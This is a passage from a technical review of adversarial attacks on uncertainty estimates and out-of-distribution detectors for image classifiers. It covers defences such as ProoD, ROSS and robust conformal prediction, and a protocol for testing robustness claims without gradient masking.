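The methods above lower confidence or reshape the features. Everett and colleagues instead trained ensembles of dropout networks so that their epistemic uncertainty rises as an image moves away from the training data. They used only familiar images. At each training step, they alter an image $x$ by a random amount ε in the direction that most reduces the mutual information $U$, which gives $x'$. They then minimise

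$$L(x, y) \;+\; \beta\left(\frac{U(x') - U(x)}{\ln K} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\right)^2$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is 0.02 and β is 5. With ten classes and an ε of 0.01, the loss rewards a rise in uncertainty of 1.15 nats, half the maximum entropy. A step that would normally lower the uncertainty should therefore raise it.

The table shows the average share of unfamiliar images caught at false-alarm rates up to 1%, calculated from the published scores.

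| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | New training, no attack | New training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clothing | 24% | about 1% | 84% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 50% | 14% | 36% | 68% |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 2% | 94% | 90% |
| 200 ImageNet classes, Adaptiope | 6% | about 1% | 16% | 6% |

The method clearly improved detection on digits and house numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, it detected fewer unaltered out-of-distribution images than ordinary training did. The attack also failed on the house numbers in that test, because it made them easier to detect than if they had been left unaltered.

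Everett and colleagues tested only the one-step attack they had used in training and left stronger attacks to future work. Training teaches the network to become uncertain in the direction of that step, but an attacker who takes many steps can change direction along the way. Lu and colleagues' tests of their retrained CLIP have a similar gap, because the attacks did not target the model's uncertainty.

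The new training lowered accuracy by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on the ImageNet classes. GPU time rose from 1.25 to 2.8 hours on CIFAR-10 and from 14 to 39 hours on ImageNet, because the uncertainty depends on all five networks and they have to train together.

### A probability distribution over attacks

Training against one attack can leave a network open to others. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, treat the attacker's choice as one more unknown. They describe it with a distribution $p(x' \mid x, w)$ over altered versions $x'$ of an image $x$, given the network's weights $w$. They then train a Bayesian neural network to maximise

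$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\left[\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\ln p(y_i \mid x', w)\big]\right] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p\big)$$

This is the objective of variational inference with altered images in place of the originals. If the distribution contains only the worst attack and $q$ contains only one set of weights, the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training. In one version, the distribution mixes several kinds of attack with varied settings. In another, a second network learns to produce the attacks.

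Another strategy keeps the normal training and tries to undo the attack at test time. It computes how likely an attack would be to turn each training image into the input, then averages the network's predictions for the training images, weighted by those likelihoods. This requires the whole training set at test time. Because the weights always add up to one, an input that resembles no training image still gets a prediction based on training images, so the method can't be relied on to flag it.

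Arce and colleagues tested these methods on MNIST with changes of total length 2, or about 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly. The table includes the average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct digit.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Clean loss | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training with one-step attacks | 87% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
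| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Learned attacker | 96% | 60% | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| Undoing the attack | 89% | 81% | 3.46 | 4.10 |

The mixture kept clean accuracy high and did much better under attack, although adversarial training with many-step attacks would be a harder comparison. It still got 30% of the attacked digits wrong, and those mistakes were severe. If the correct answers added little to the loss, each mistake added about 9.6 on average, which means the network gave the correct digit a probability below 0.01%.

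The framework also covers regression. On a dataset of wine ratings, attacks raised an undefended network's typical error from 0.75 to about 15, but the mixture's only from 0.74 to 1.1.

Arce and colleagues also used an attack they call PGD+, after Feng and colleagues. In their version, the second stage raises the entropy, whereas in the original it lowers it, so their tests don't cover an attacker who wants a wrong and confident answer. In their selective-prediction test, the attacker made predictions more uncertain for digits and less uncertain for pictures of clothing. When the more uncertain half of the images was rejected, the mixture and the learned attacker gave the highest accuracy at every attack strength.

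The perturbation budget was also fairly small. Feng and colleagues allowed every pixel of a digit to change by up to 0.3, which can produce a total change with a Euclidean length of 8.4.

### A proven limit on confidence

*Interval bound propagation* computes a limit on a network's output that no attack within the budget can exceed. It starts with the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take, $\underline{x} = x - \varepsilon$ and $\bar x = x + \varepsilon$. To find the highest possible output of a layer, it combines positive weights $W_+$ with the upper ends of these ranges and negative weights $W_-$ with the lower ends:

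$$\bar h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_+\,\bar x + W_-\,\underline{x} + b\big)$$

The lowest output is calculated the same way with the ends swapped, and the resulting ranges become the inputs to the next layer. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1, inputs 0.5 and 0.4, and ε is 0.01, its output lies between 0.57 and 0.63.

The ranges always contain the true values but can be too wide. Suppose two units always have the same output, somewhere between 0.57 and 0.63. Their difference is zero, but the method treats the outputs as unrelated and computes a range of −0.06 to 0.06. This extra width accumulates over layers, so the method works best on shallow networks.

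A method called GOOD uses these bounds to train a classifier to have low confidence throughout the neighbourhood of each outlier photograph. In tests by Meinke and colleagues, the shallow network it needs reached only 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same method reached less than 25% on CIFAR-100.

Their own method, ProoD, divides the work between two networks. A small one estimates the probability $s(x)$ that an image is familiar, and only this network needs bounds. The other is an ordinary deep classifier with class probabilities $p_k(x)$. The combined prediction for $K$ classes is

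$$s(x)\,p_k(x) + \frac{1 - s(x)}{K}$$

Since $p_k$ can't exceed 1, an upper bound $\bar s$ on the small network's output limits the confidence to $\bar s + (1-\bar s)/K$. With ten classes and $\bar s = 0.3$, no attack within the budget can raise the confidence above 37%, even if it completely fools the deep classifier.

ProoD also limits confidence far from the data. The last layer of the small network has only negative weights, and its inputs are never negative because they come from ReLU units. As an image moves away from the data, these inputs grow in almost every direction and push $s$ towards zero. The combined prediction then becomes uniform, so the ReLU theorem no longer applies to it. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which $s$ stays high and found none.

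The next table compares networks trained on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 0.01. "Guaranteed" is a lower bound on the detector's AUROC on these test images under any attack within that budget.

| Method | Accuracy | CIFAR-100: clean | Attacked | Guaranteed | House numbers: clean | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 90.0% | 0.7% | 0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
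| GOOD | 87.4% | 76.7% | 57.1% | 47.1% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD, small network alone | – | 62.9% | 57.8% | 57.1% | 72.6% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD matched a normal network in accuracy and in detecting out-of-distribution inputs that had not been attacked. Its guaranteed detection scores are almost as high as its scores under actual attacks, so a better attack could lower the latter only slightly. But on CIFAR-100 images the guaranteed scores are close to 50%, so an attacker can still make the detector useless there. ProoD does prevent the attacker from reversing the detector's ranking almost completely, which is possible with an ordinary network.

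The small network alone has a better guarantee but is poor at detecting unfamiliar images that haven't been altered. Engineers can adjust the balance between the two by adding a constant to its output before the final step. The guarantees were better on larger photographs. When the familiar images were ImageNet animals, the guaranteed AUROC was 58% for flowers, 67% for aircraft and 66% for cars.

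The guarantee gives almost no protection to a system with a fixed threshold. When Meinke and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar CIFAR-10 images, the guarantee ensured only that an attacker could get no more than 99.9% of the CIFAR-100 images accepted, and actual attacks achieved 99.7%. An AUROC near 50% means that the model can be more confident on attacked images than on about half of the familiar ones. Accepting 95% of familiar images requires a much lower threshold, so nearly every attacked image passes.

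The certified budget of 0.01 is larger than the 1/255 that was enough to make CLIP overconfident, but less than a third of the common 8/255. Meinke and colleagues also calculated bounds for the same networks at 8/255, where ProoD's guaranteed AUROC was 39% on CIFAR-100 and 47% on house numbers. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, it was 14% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on house numbers.

The small network took about 16 hours to train on one GPU for CIFAR and 44 for the ImageNet animals, and it adds less than a third to the classifier's memory. ProoD needs outlier photographs for training, and it doesn't guarantee a low limit on confidence for a new kind of unfamiliar image. It also guarantees nothing about altered familiar images, so an attacker can still alter a photo of a truck so that the classifier confidently labels it a frog.

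### Random noise at test time

ROSS, the detector that Stoica and colleagues proposed in 2026, works with an existing network. It makes 25 copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and computes an ordinary detection score for every copy. High scores mean that the image seems familiar. If $m$ is the median of the 25 scores and $d$ is their typical distance from it (the median absolute deviation), the final score is

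$$\min(m, t) + \max(0,\, m - t)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{d}\right)$$

where $t$ is a threshold that 95% of familiar images exceed and λ is 0.05. Suppose $t$ is 2 and $m$ is 3. The final score is then 3.5 if the scores are stable, with $d$ at 0.1, and 3.1 if they vary more, with $d$ at 0.5. Images below the threshold get no bonus, because some very unfamiliar images also have stable scores.

Stronger noise gives more protection but makes unaltered images harder to judge. The table shows the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 when ROSS uses an entropy-based score and the attacker tries to make unfamiliar images look familiar.

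| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 55.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 (default) | 84.7% | 71.6% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.2% | 50.5% |

Without ROSS, the same score fell to 24.1% at 4/255 and 3.5% at 8/255. The improvement is large, but at 8/255 the default version is only slightly better than guessing. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the default version accepted 88% of the attacked unfamiliar ones. It did about equally well when the attacker instead tried to get familiar images rejected.

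ROSS relies on scores varying more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. They did on CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, where stability alone had average AUROCs of 34% and 38%, so familiar images tended to have the less stable scores. The full method did almost exactly as well as the median on those two datasets, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from averaging out the noise.

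Stoica and colleagues measured 11.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 9.6 for a plain softmax score. The difference is small because a graphics card can process the 25 copies in parallel. On hardware that is already fully occupied, 25 copies would take close to 25 times the computation. Five copies gave nearly the same AUROC as 25.

The main attack didn't account for the noise, since it used the gradient of the ordinary score on the image without noise. In a smaller test at 4/255, with ROSS using five noisy copies, the attacker targeted the ROSS score itself and averaged gradients over noisy copies. This attack was weaker, leaving the AUROC about three points higher than the main attack did. Stoica and colleagues take this as evidence that the simpler attack is the right test. But Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector also did poorly, and a simpler objective then beat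 the detector. An attacker could try more noisy copies per step or replace the median with a smoother function.

Taking the median of noisy scores can provide a guarantee, though ROSS does not claim one. If the attacker's change has length δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the exact median of the altered image's scores lies between the $\Phi(-\delta/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\delta/\sigma)$ quantiles of the original image's scores, where Φ is the normal distribution function. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 1/255 gives a length of 0.22. If σ is 0.1, the median could then move anywhere between the 1.5th and 98.5th percentiles of the original scores. Changing each value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, and the limits then exclude practically nothing.

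### Sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of labels, and a larger set indicates more doubt. An engineer chooses a score $s(x, y)$ that is high when label $y$ fits image $x$ badly, such as one minus the label's probability. The engineer then scores the correct label for each of a few thousand held-out images and sets a threshold $q$ so that about 90% of these scores fall below it. For a new image, the system outputs every label with a score of at most $q$. If the new image comes from the same source as the held-out ones, the set contains the correct label with at least 90% probability.

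An attacker can raise the correct label's score above $q$ and so remove it from the set. Gendler and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, prevent this by averaging the score over random noise $v$ with standard deviation σ:

$$\tilde s(x, y) = \Phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_v[s(x+v, y)]\big)$$

Changing the image by a distance δ can't change this smoothed score by more than δ/σ. If the correct label scores at most $q$ on the original image, it scores at most $q + \delta/\sigma$ on the attacked image. Raising the threshold by δ/σ therefore restores the 90% coverage.

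The higher threshold also adds wrong labels to the prediction set. Suppose four labels have smoothed scores of −1.0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.4, and the normal threshold $q$ is 0.2. The normal set contains only the first label. With δ at half of σ, the threshold rises to 0.7 and the set contains three labels, even if nobody has altered the image.

In practice, the computer can only estimate the average from a limited number of noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, showed that the original guarantee does not account for the error in this estimate. After they corrected it, the sets contained every label on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Changes to the score and the training made the sets up to about four, five and 17 times smaller respectively, which still leaves around 60 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels in the set. Zargarbashi and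 Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, produced smaller sets with far fewer noisy copies, about 150 for a CIFAR-10 image.

For familiar images, this guarantee limits how often the model can be both confident and wrong. If the correct label is in the set at least 90% of the time, a set whose only label is wrong can occur at most 10% of the time, whatever the attacker does within the budget. The 10% is an average over all images, so the errors may be concentrated in one class or one group of patients. The budget limits the total length of the change. A guarantee for a length of 0.25 does not cover an attack that moves every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, because that change is about seven times as long. The guarantee does not apply to unfamiliar images, because none of the available labels is correct for them.

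## How should claims of robust uncertainty be tested?

For most defences, the evidence of robustness is a failed attack. An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak, and the result looks the same either way. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025), for example, reports that MC dropout's uncertainty about photographs of faces rose sharply under FGSM, PGD and a similar attack, and calls this uncertainty a reliable signal for flagging unusual inputs. Those are standard attacks on the label, so the result is weak evidence of how the signal would hold up against an attacker who also tries to keep the uncertainty low.

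### Errors that weaken an attack

Attack software usually expects a network's logits and applies softmax to them. A Bayesian network or an ensemble averages probabilities, so its output has already been through softmax. If the tester passes in those probabilities, the software applies softmax a second time.

Suppose a classifier with ten classes sees a truck and is completely certain that it is a frog. The probabilities are 1 for "frog" and 0 for the other nine labels. After the second softmax, "truck" gets

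$$\frac{e^0}{e^1 + 9e^0} = \frac{1}{11.72} = 0.085$$

and the loss is $-\ln 0.085 = 2.46$. The loss can't go higher, however wrong the network is. If the network is completely certain of "truck", the loss is 1.46, so the whole range from right to wrong is only 1 wide. In the next table, "frog" gets all the probability that "truck" does not, and the slope is how fast the loss grows as the attacker lowers the logit for "truck" relative to "frog".

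| Probability of "truck" | Correct loss | Slope | Loss with double softmax | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.47 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.92 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 2.45 | 0.011 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1.00 | 2.46 | 0.0001 |

Once the network is wrong, the slope of the correct loss stays close to 1, while the double softmax makes it shrink towards zero. FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient, so a small slope alone doesn't weaken them until the computer rounds it to zero, but the double softmax can also change the gradient's direction. If the correct class, "truck", has a probability of 0.01, "frog" 0.60 and "deer" 0.39, the correct loss grows when the logit for "deer" rises, while the faulty loss grows when it falls. The error also affects attacks that target both the label and the uncertainty. With ten classes, total uncertainty can vary by 2.3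 nats and the faulty loss by only 1, so a penalty on uncertainty can easily outweigh the reward for a wrong label.

A second error is to attack an ensemble or a Bayesian network with the average of the separate gradients instead of the gradient of the loss on the averaged prediction. Averaging the gradients wastes effort on networks that are already fooled, and it can even raise the predicted probability of the correct class. Suppose three binary classifiers have logits of 1.5, 1.5 and −6 for the correct class, which gives an average probability of 0.55. The attacker can either lower the first two logits by 2 and raise the third by 2, or do the reverse. Averaging the gradients favors the second option, which raises the average probability to 0.65, although the first would lower it to 0.26.

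| | Networks 1 and 2 | Network 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.82 | 0.002 | 0.55 |
| Following the loss of the average | 0.38 | 0.018 | 0.26 |
| Following the average of the gradients | 0.97 | 0.0003 | 0.65 |

The first attack succeeds. The second makes the already fooled network even more wrong, but the ensemble ends up more confident in the correct label.

Using only one randomly drawn network per step is even worse. In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) re-examined a Bayesian network trained on attacked images. It kept 21.1% accuracy against an attack that drew one network per step, compared with 10.8% for an ordinary network with similar training. When Zimmermann averaged the gradients of many draws, the Bayesian network's accuracy fell to 8.6%, erasing its advantage. He averaged separate gradients, so an attack on the averaged prediction might have lowered accuracy further.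 Feng and colleagues found both errors, the double softmax and the averaged gradients, in the code of another method for training robust Bayesian networks. They reported that an HMC network's accuracy on attacked pictures of clothing was 40% with the errors and around 6% without them.

Very large logits cause a third problem. In a two-class problem, if the correct class's logit leads by 20, the other class has a probability of about 0.000000002. In 32-bit arithmetic the correct class's probability then rounds to exactly 1, and any gradient computed from one minus that probability is zero. With a lead of about 100, the other class's probability also rounds to zero. When the gradient is zero, the attack leaves the image unchanged. Feng and colleagues solved this by dividing the logits by 100 while computing the attack, then testing the altered images on the original network. A lead of 200 becomes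 a lead of 2, which gives a usable gradient. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traced zero gradients in classifiers of voting data to the same rounding and avoided it with a loss that uses differences between logits.

These are all cases of *gradient masking*, in which the attacker gets a useless gradient although the model is still easy to fool. Some defences cause it by design, for instance by compressing the image before classifying it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, found no single procedure that deals with masking across deterministic, random and multimodal models and AI agents.

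### A test protocol

Feng and colleagues drew up recommendations for testing Bayesian networks. Together with checks from newer work, they suggest the following protocol for any uncertainty estimate:

1. State the threat model, meaning what the attacker knows, what the attacker wants and which changes are allowed. Run the model as it will run in use, with dropout switched on if the uncertainty depends on it and with normalisation layers fixed.
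2. Attack the label and the uncertainty together, using the same score that the system uses to reject inputs.
3. Try several weights λ between the two goals and report the most successful. A real attacker can even choose a different weight for each image, so it is better still to count an image as broken if any weight worked.
4. Raise the budget ε until the model breaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 1 lets the attacker replace any image with a clean image of another class, so almost every attack must succeed. If success levels off well before that or falls, the attack is faulty.
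5. Add random noise of the same size as a control. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, noise lowered the MC dropout detector's score on CIFAR-10 only from 99.37% to 99.35%, while PGD lowered it to 23%. An attack that does hardly better than noise, as in Gal and Smith's HMC experiment, may mean either a robust model or a weak attack.
6. Try transferred attacks and attacks without gradients. When gradients faded during their attack on a dropout network, Feng and colleagues first attacked the network with dropout switched off and continued from the resulting images.
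7. Set the threshold on clean images, for example so that it flags 5% of them, and report how many attacks get through. Check also that the attacks changed the label and stayed within the budget.

Steps 4 and 6 help reveal gradient masking. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one defence based on image compression did well when the attacker used gradients computed through the defence, but failed against black-box attacks and against attacks that took their gradients from a smooth stand-in for the compression step. An attacker with less information should not do better than one with more, so a result like this means the better-informed attacker's gradients were poor.

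The choice of threat model can determine the result. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check a classifier's answers, using attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the verifier caught 39% of such attacks on CIFAR-10. It caught under 3% of attacks that instead limited the Euclidean length of the whole change to 3.0. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a length of only 1.7, so the second kind of attack could make a larger change overall as well as concentrate it on fewer values.

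They also attacked four simpler detectors. Each attack targeted the detector's own score, which makes the comparison fair. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell to about 3% for softmax confidence and 2% for a score based on all the logits.

### TriScore's authors attack their own detector

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) is a detector for already-trained image classifiers that combines three signals: how unusual the logits are, how close the image seems to a decision boundary, and how much the prediction changes when the image is mirrored or slightly cropped. An attack that leaves one signal looking normal may still disturb another. Gursoy and Mansard tested it on four ImageNet classifiers with ten attacks that target the label, mostly with a budget of 4/255. TriScore had a higher average AUROC than 15 existing detectors on all four classifiers.

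Gursoy and Mansard then gave an attacker full access to the detector. Some parts of TriScore are awkward to differentiate, so they approximated the gradient and checked that their differentiable version reproduced the real scores on clean images. At each of 40 steps, the attacker combined the gradient that makes the label wrong with λ times the gradient that lowers TriScore. Both gradients had the same length, so a λ of 1 gives the two goals equal weight. The table shows the share of images that were both misclassified and undetected when the detection threshold flags 5% of clean images.

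| Classifier | λ = 0 (label only) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

Almost every attack on Swin-T gets past TriScore when the attack uses the best weight, although TriScore seems to protect Swin-T well against the label-only attack. Across all four classifiers, using the best weight instead of the label-only attack raises the attack success rate from 16–77% to 86–99%.

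The last two columns show why the sweep matters. A tester who tried only a λ of 4 could truthfully report that an adaptive attack succeeded at most 24% of the time. On RegNet, that is a third of the plain accuracy attack's success rate. With so much weight on the detector, the attack probably made many images look more familiar without changing their labels.

Even the best figures are lower limits, since the attack ran only once per image, without restarts. Images made to fool TriScore also evaded five standard detectors at least 99% of the time, although the attacker didn't target them. Gursoy and Mansard say that TriScore isn't robust to an attacker who knows about it, and they limit their claim to attacks on the classifier alone.

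### What the usual measures leave out

The same paper shows how little an AUROC can reveal about a system with a fixed threshold. These results are for the ten label-only attacks:

| Classifier | AUROC | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| RegNet | 72.0% | 10.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 63.1% | 6.4% |
| Swin-T | 65.9% | 6.8% |

A detector that flagged images at random would catch 5%. On the two classifiers in the lower rows, TriScore hardly did better.

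The figure for Swin-T is also hard to reconcile with the label-only result in the previous table. If the attack with a λ of 0 fooled the classifier nearly every time, as the joint attack did, TriScore must have caught about 84% of those images, but it caught 6.8% of the images from the ten standard attacks. Both tests used attacks on the label, so the result of such a test may depend heavily on which attack the tester picks.

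Vashagh and Razavi-Far report an even larger gap. On house numbers, under the attack with a limit on total length, their verifier had an AUROC of 71.5% but caught only 2.4% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

For example, suppose a model classifies 100 clean images correctly and misclassifies 100 attacked images. Every attacked image has higher uncertainty than 72 of the clean images and lower uncertainty than the other 28. The AUROC is 72%, and the area under the risk-coverage curve is about 26%, compared with 50% for random rejection. Both numbers look reasonably good, but a threshold that flags five clean images catches none of the attacks.

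The area under the risk-coverage curve also depends on how many attacked images the tester includes. With one attacked image instead of 100, the area falls to about 0.3%, although the system still accepts that image.

The share of inputs that are both misclassified and undetected avoids these problems because it counts actual failures at one realistic threshold. But the share may be low because the classifier is robust, even if the detector is useless, so testers should also report how often the attack changed the label. The share also excludes attacks that make the system reject correct answers.

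| Measure | What it averages or counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | All pairs of a clean and an attacked input | Performance at the threshold in use, and whether the label changed |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | Error rate at every level of coverage | Performance at the threshold in use, and how rare attacks are in practice |
| Misclassified and undetected | Harmful answers at one threshold | Other thresholds, whether the classifier or the detector stopped the rest, and rejected correct answers |

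Papers on OOD detection often report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar or attacked images. For TriScore on Swin-T, this rate was 80%. An operator needs a sample of the attacks to set that threshold, but needs only clean images to set one that limits false alarms.

### An anomaly detector that kept some robustness

Not every detector collapses under an adaptive attack. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) studied a system that checks photographs of manufactured parts for defects. It divides each photograph into small patches, computes each patch's features with a large pretrained network, and measures how far the patch is from the nearest patch in a few photographs of flawless parts. Its score is therefore a distance in feature space, as in a distance-aware network.

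The nearest patch can change with every small step, so the gradient of the distance to the nearest patch is too noisy for PGD. PGD's failure would have looked like robustness. Khan and Krawczyk instead trained a small network to predict the distances and used its gradients. The attack made flawless parts look defective and vice versa.

The defence shifts the picture several times at random, by up to seven pixels, and takes the median of the scores. It also passes the features through a small additional network meant to undo the attack. The adaptive attacker averaged gradients over ten random shifts and included the correcting network in the calculation. The table gives the AUROC on three collections of photographs, with four flawless examples per product and an attack budget of 8/255.

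| | MVTec-AD | VisA | MPDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 97.5% | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| No defence, PGD | 25.8% | 24.9% | 32.1% |
| Defence, no attack | 97.7% | 89.5% | 76.3% |
| Defence, PGD | 76.2% | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| Defence, adaptive attack | 67.1% | 62.5% | 55.4% |

The defence still ranked images better than chance under the adaptive attack, though only slightly on MPDD. As expected, one-step FGSM did less damage than PGD throughout. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 lowered the AUROC under PGD to 67% on MVTec-AD and 54% on VisA. Khan and Krawczyk take the gradual decline as a sign of real robustness.

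On VisA, the adaptive attack did slightly less damage than ordinary PGD even though the adaptive attacker knew more, so a better attack probably exists. The evaluation did not increase the attack budget until the detector failed completely, and it did not include a gradient-free attack. It also lacks results at a fixed false-alarm rate. If the scores of flawless and defective parts followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 67% would mean catching about 15% of defects at a 5% false-alarm rate. The result is better than TriScore's, but it may not be good enough for a factory.

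### What a detection claim implies about classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting an altered image is only slightly easier than labelling it correctly, even though a detector just has to notice that something is wrong. The result covers any classifier that can reject inputs, including a network with an uncertainty threshold.

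Such a system is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr showed how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered image, the new classifier works like this:

1. If the original system accepts the image, use its label.
2. If not, search all images within ε/2 for one that the system accepts, and use the label of that image.
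3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has changed a truck image by at most ε/2 and the system rejects the result. The search will find an accepted image, because the clean image is within ε/2 of the altered one. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 from the altered image and so at most ε from the clean one. The original system is robust at that distance, so it must have labelled the accepted image "truck".

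This classifier is impractical because the search would take far too much computation for a real neural network. But it needs no more training data than the original system, and Tramèr argues that robustness seems to be limited by data rather than computing power. A claim that implies an extremely robust classifier is therefore suspect, even if that classifier is slow.

Tramèr gives an example with two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. One is a classifier with 90% accuracy under attacks of up to 4/255. The other can reject images and is robust on 90% of images under attacks of up to 8/255. Researchers in 2021 would not have believed the first claim, because the best comparable classifier reached about 79%. The second claim implies the first, although it sounds more modest. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors in this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust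 than any that existed. Later attacks broke many of these detectors completely.

The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can serve as a detector at ε by rejecting any image that has another image within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. This detector also rejects some clean images, so its accuracy on clean images is only as high as the classifier's accuracy under attack.

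The verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far passes this check. At 8/255, 57% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 got past it, so it is robust on roughly 40% of images at best. That implies a classifier with about 40% accuracy under attack at 4/255, and existing classifiers do much better. An uncertainty threshold that stopped nearly all attacks at 8/255 would imply a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr's proof doesn't cover unfamiliar images, because it assumes that each clean image has a correct label that the system can give.
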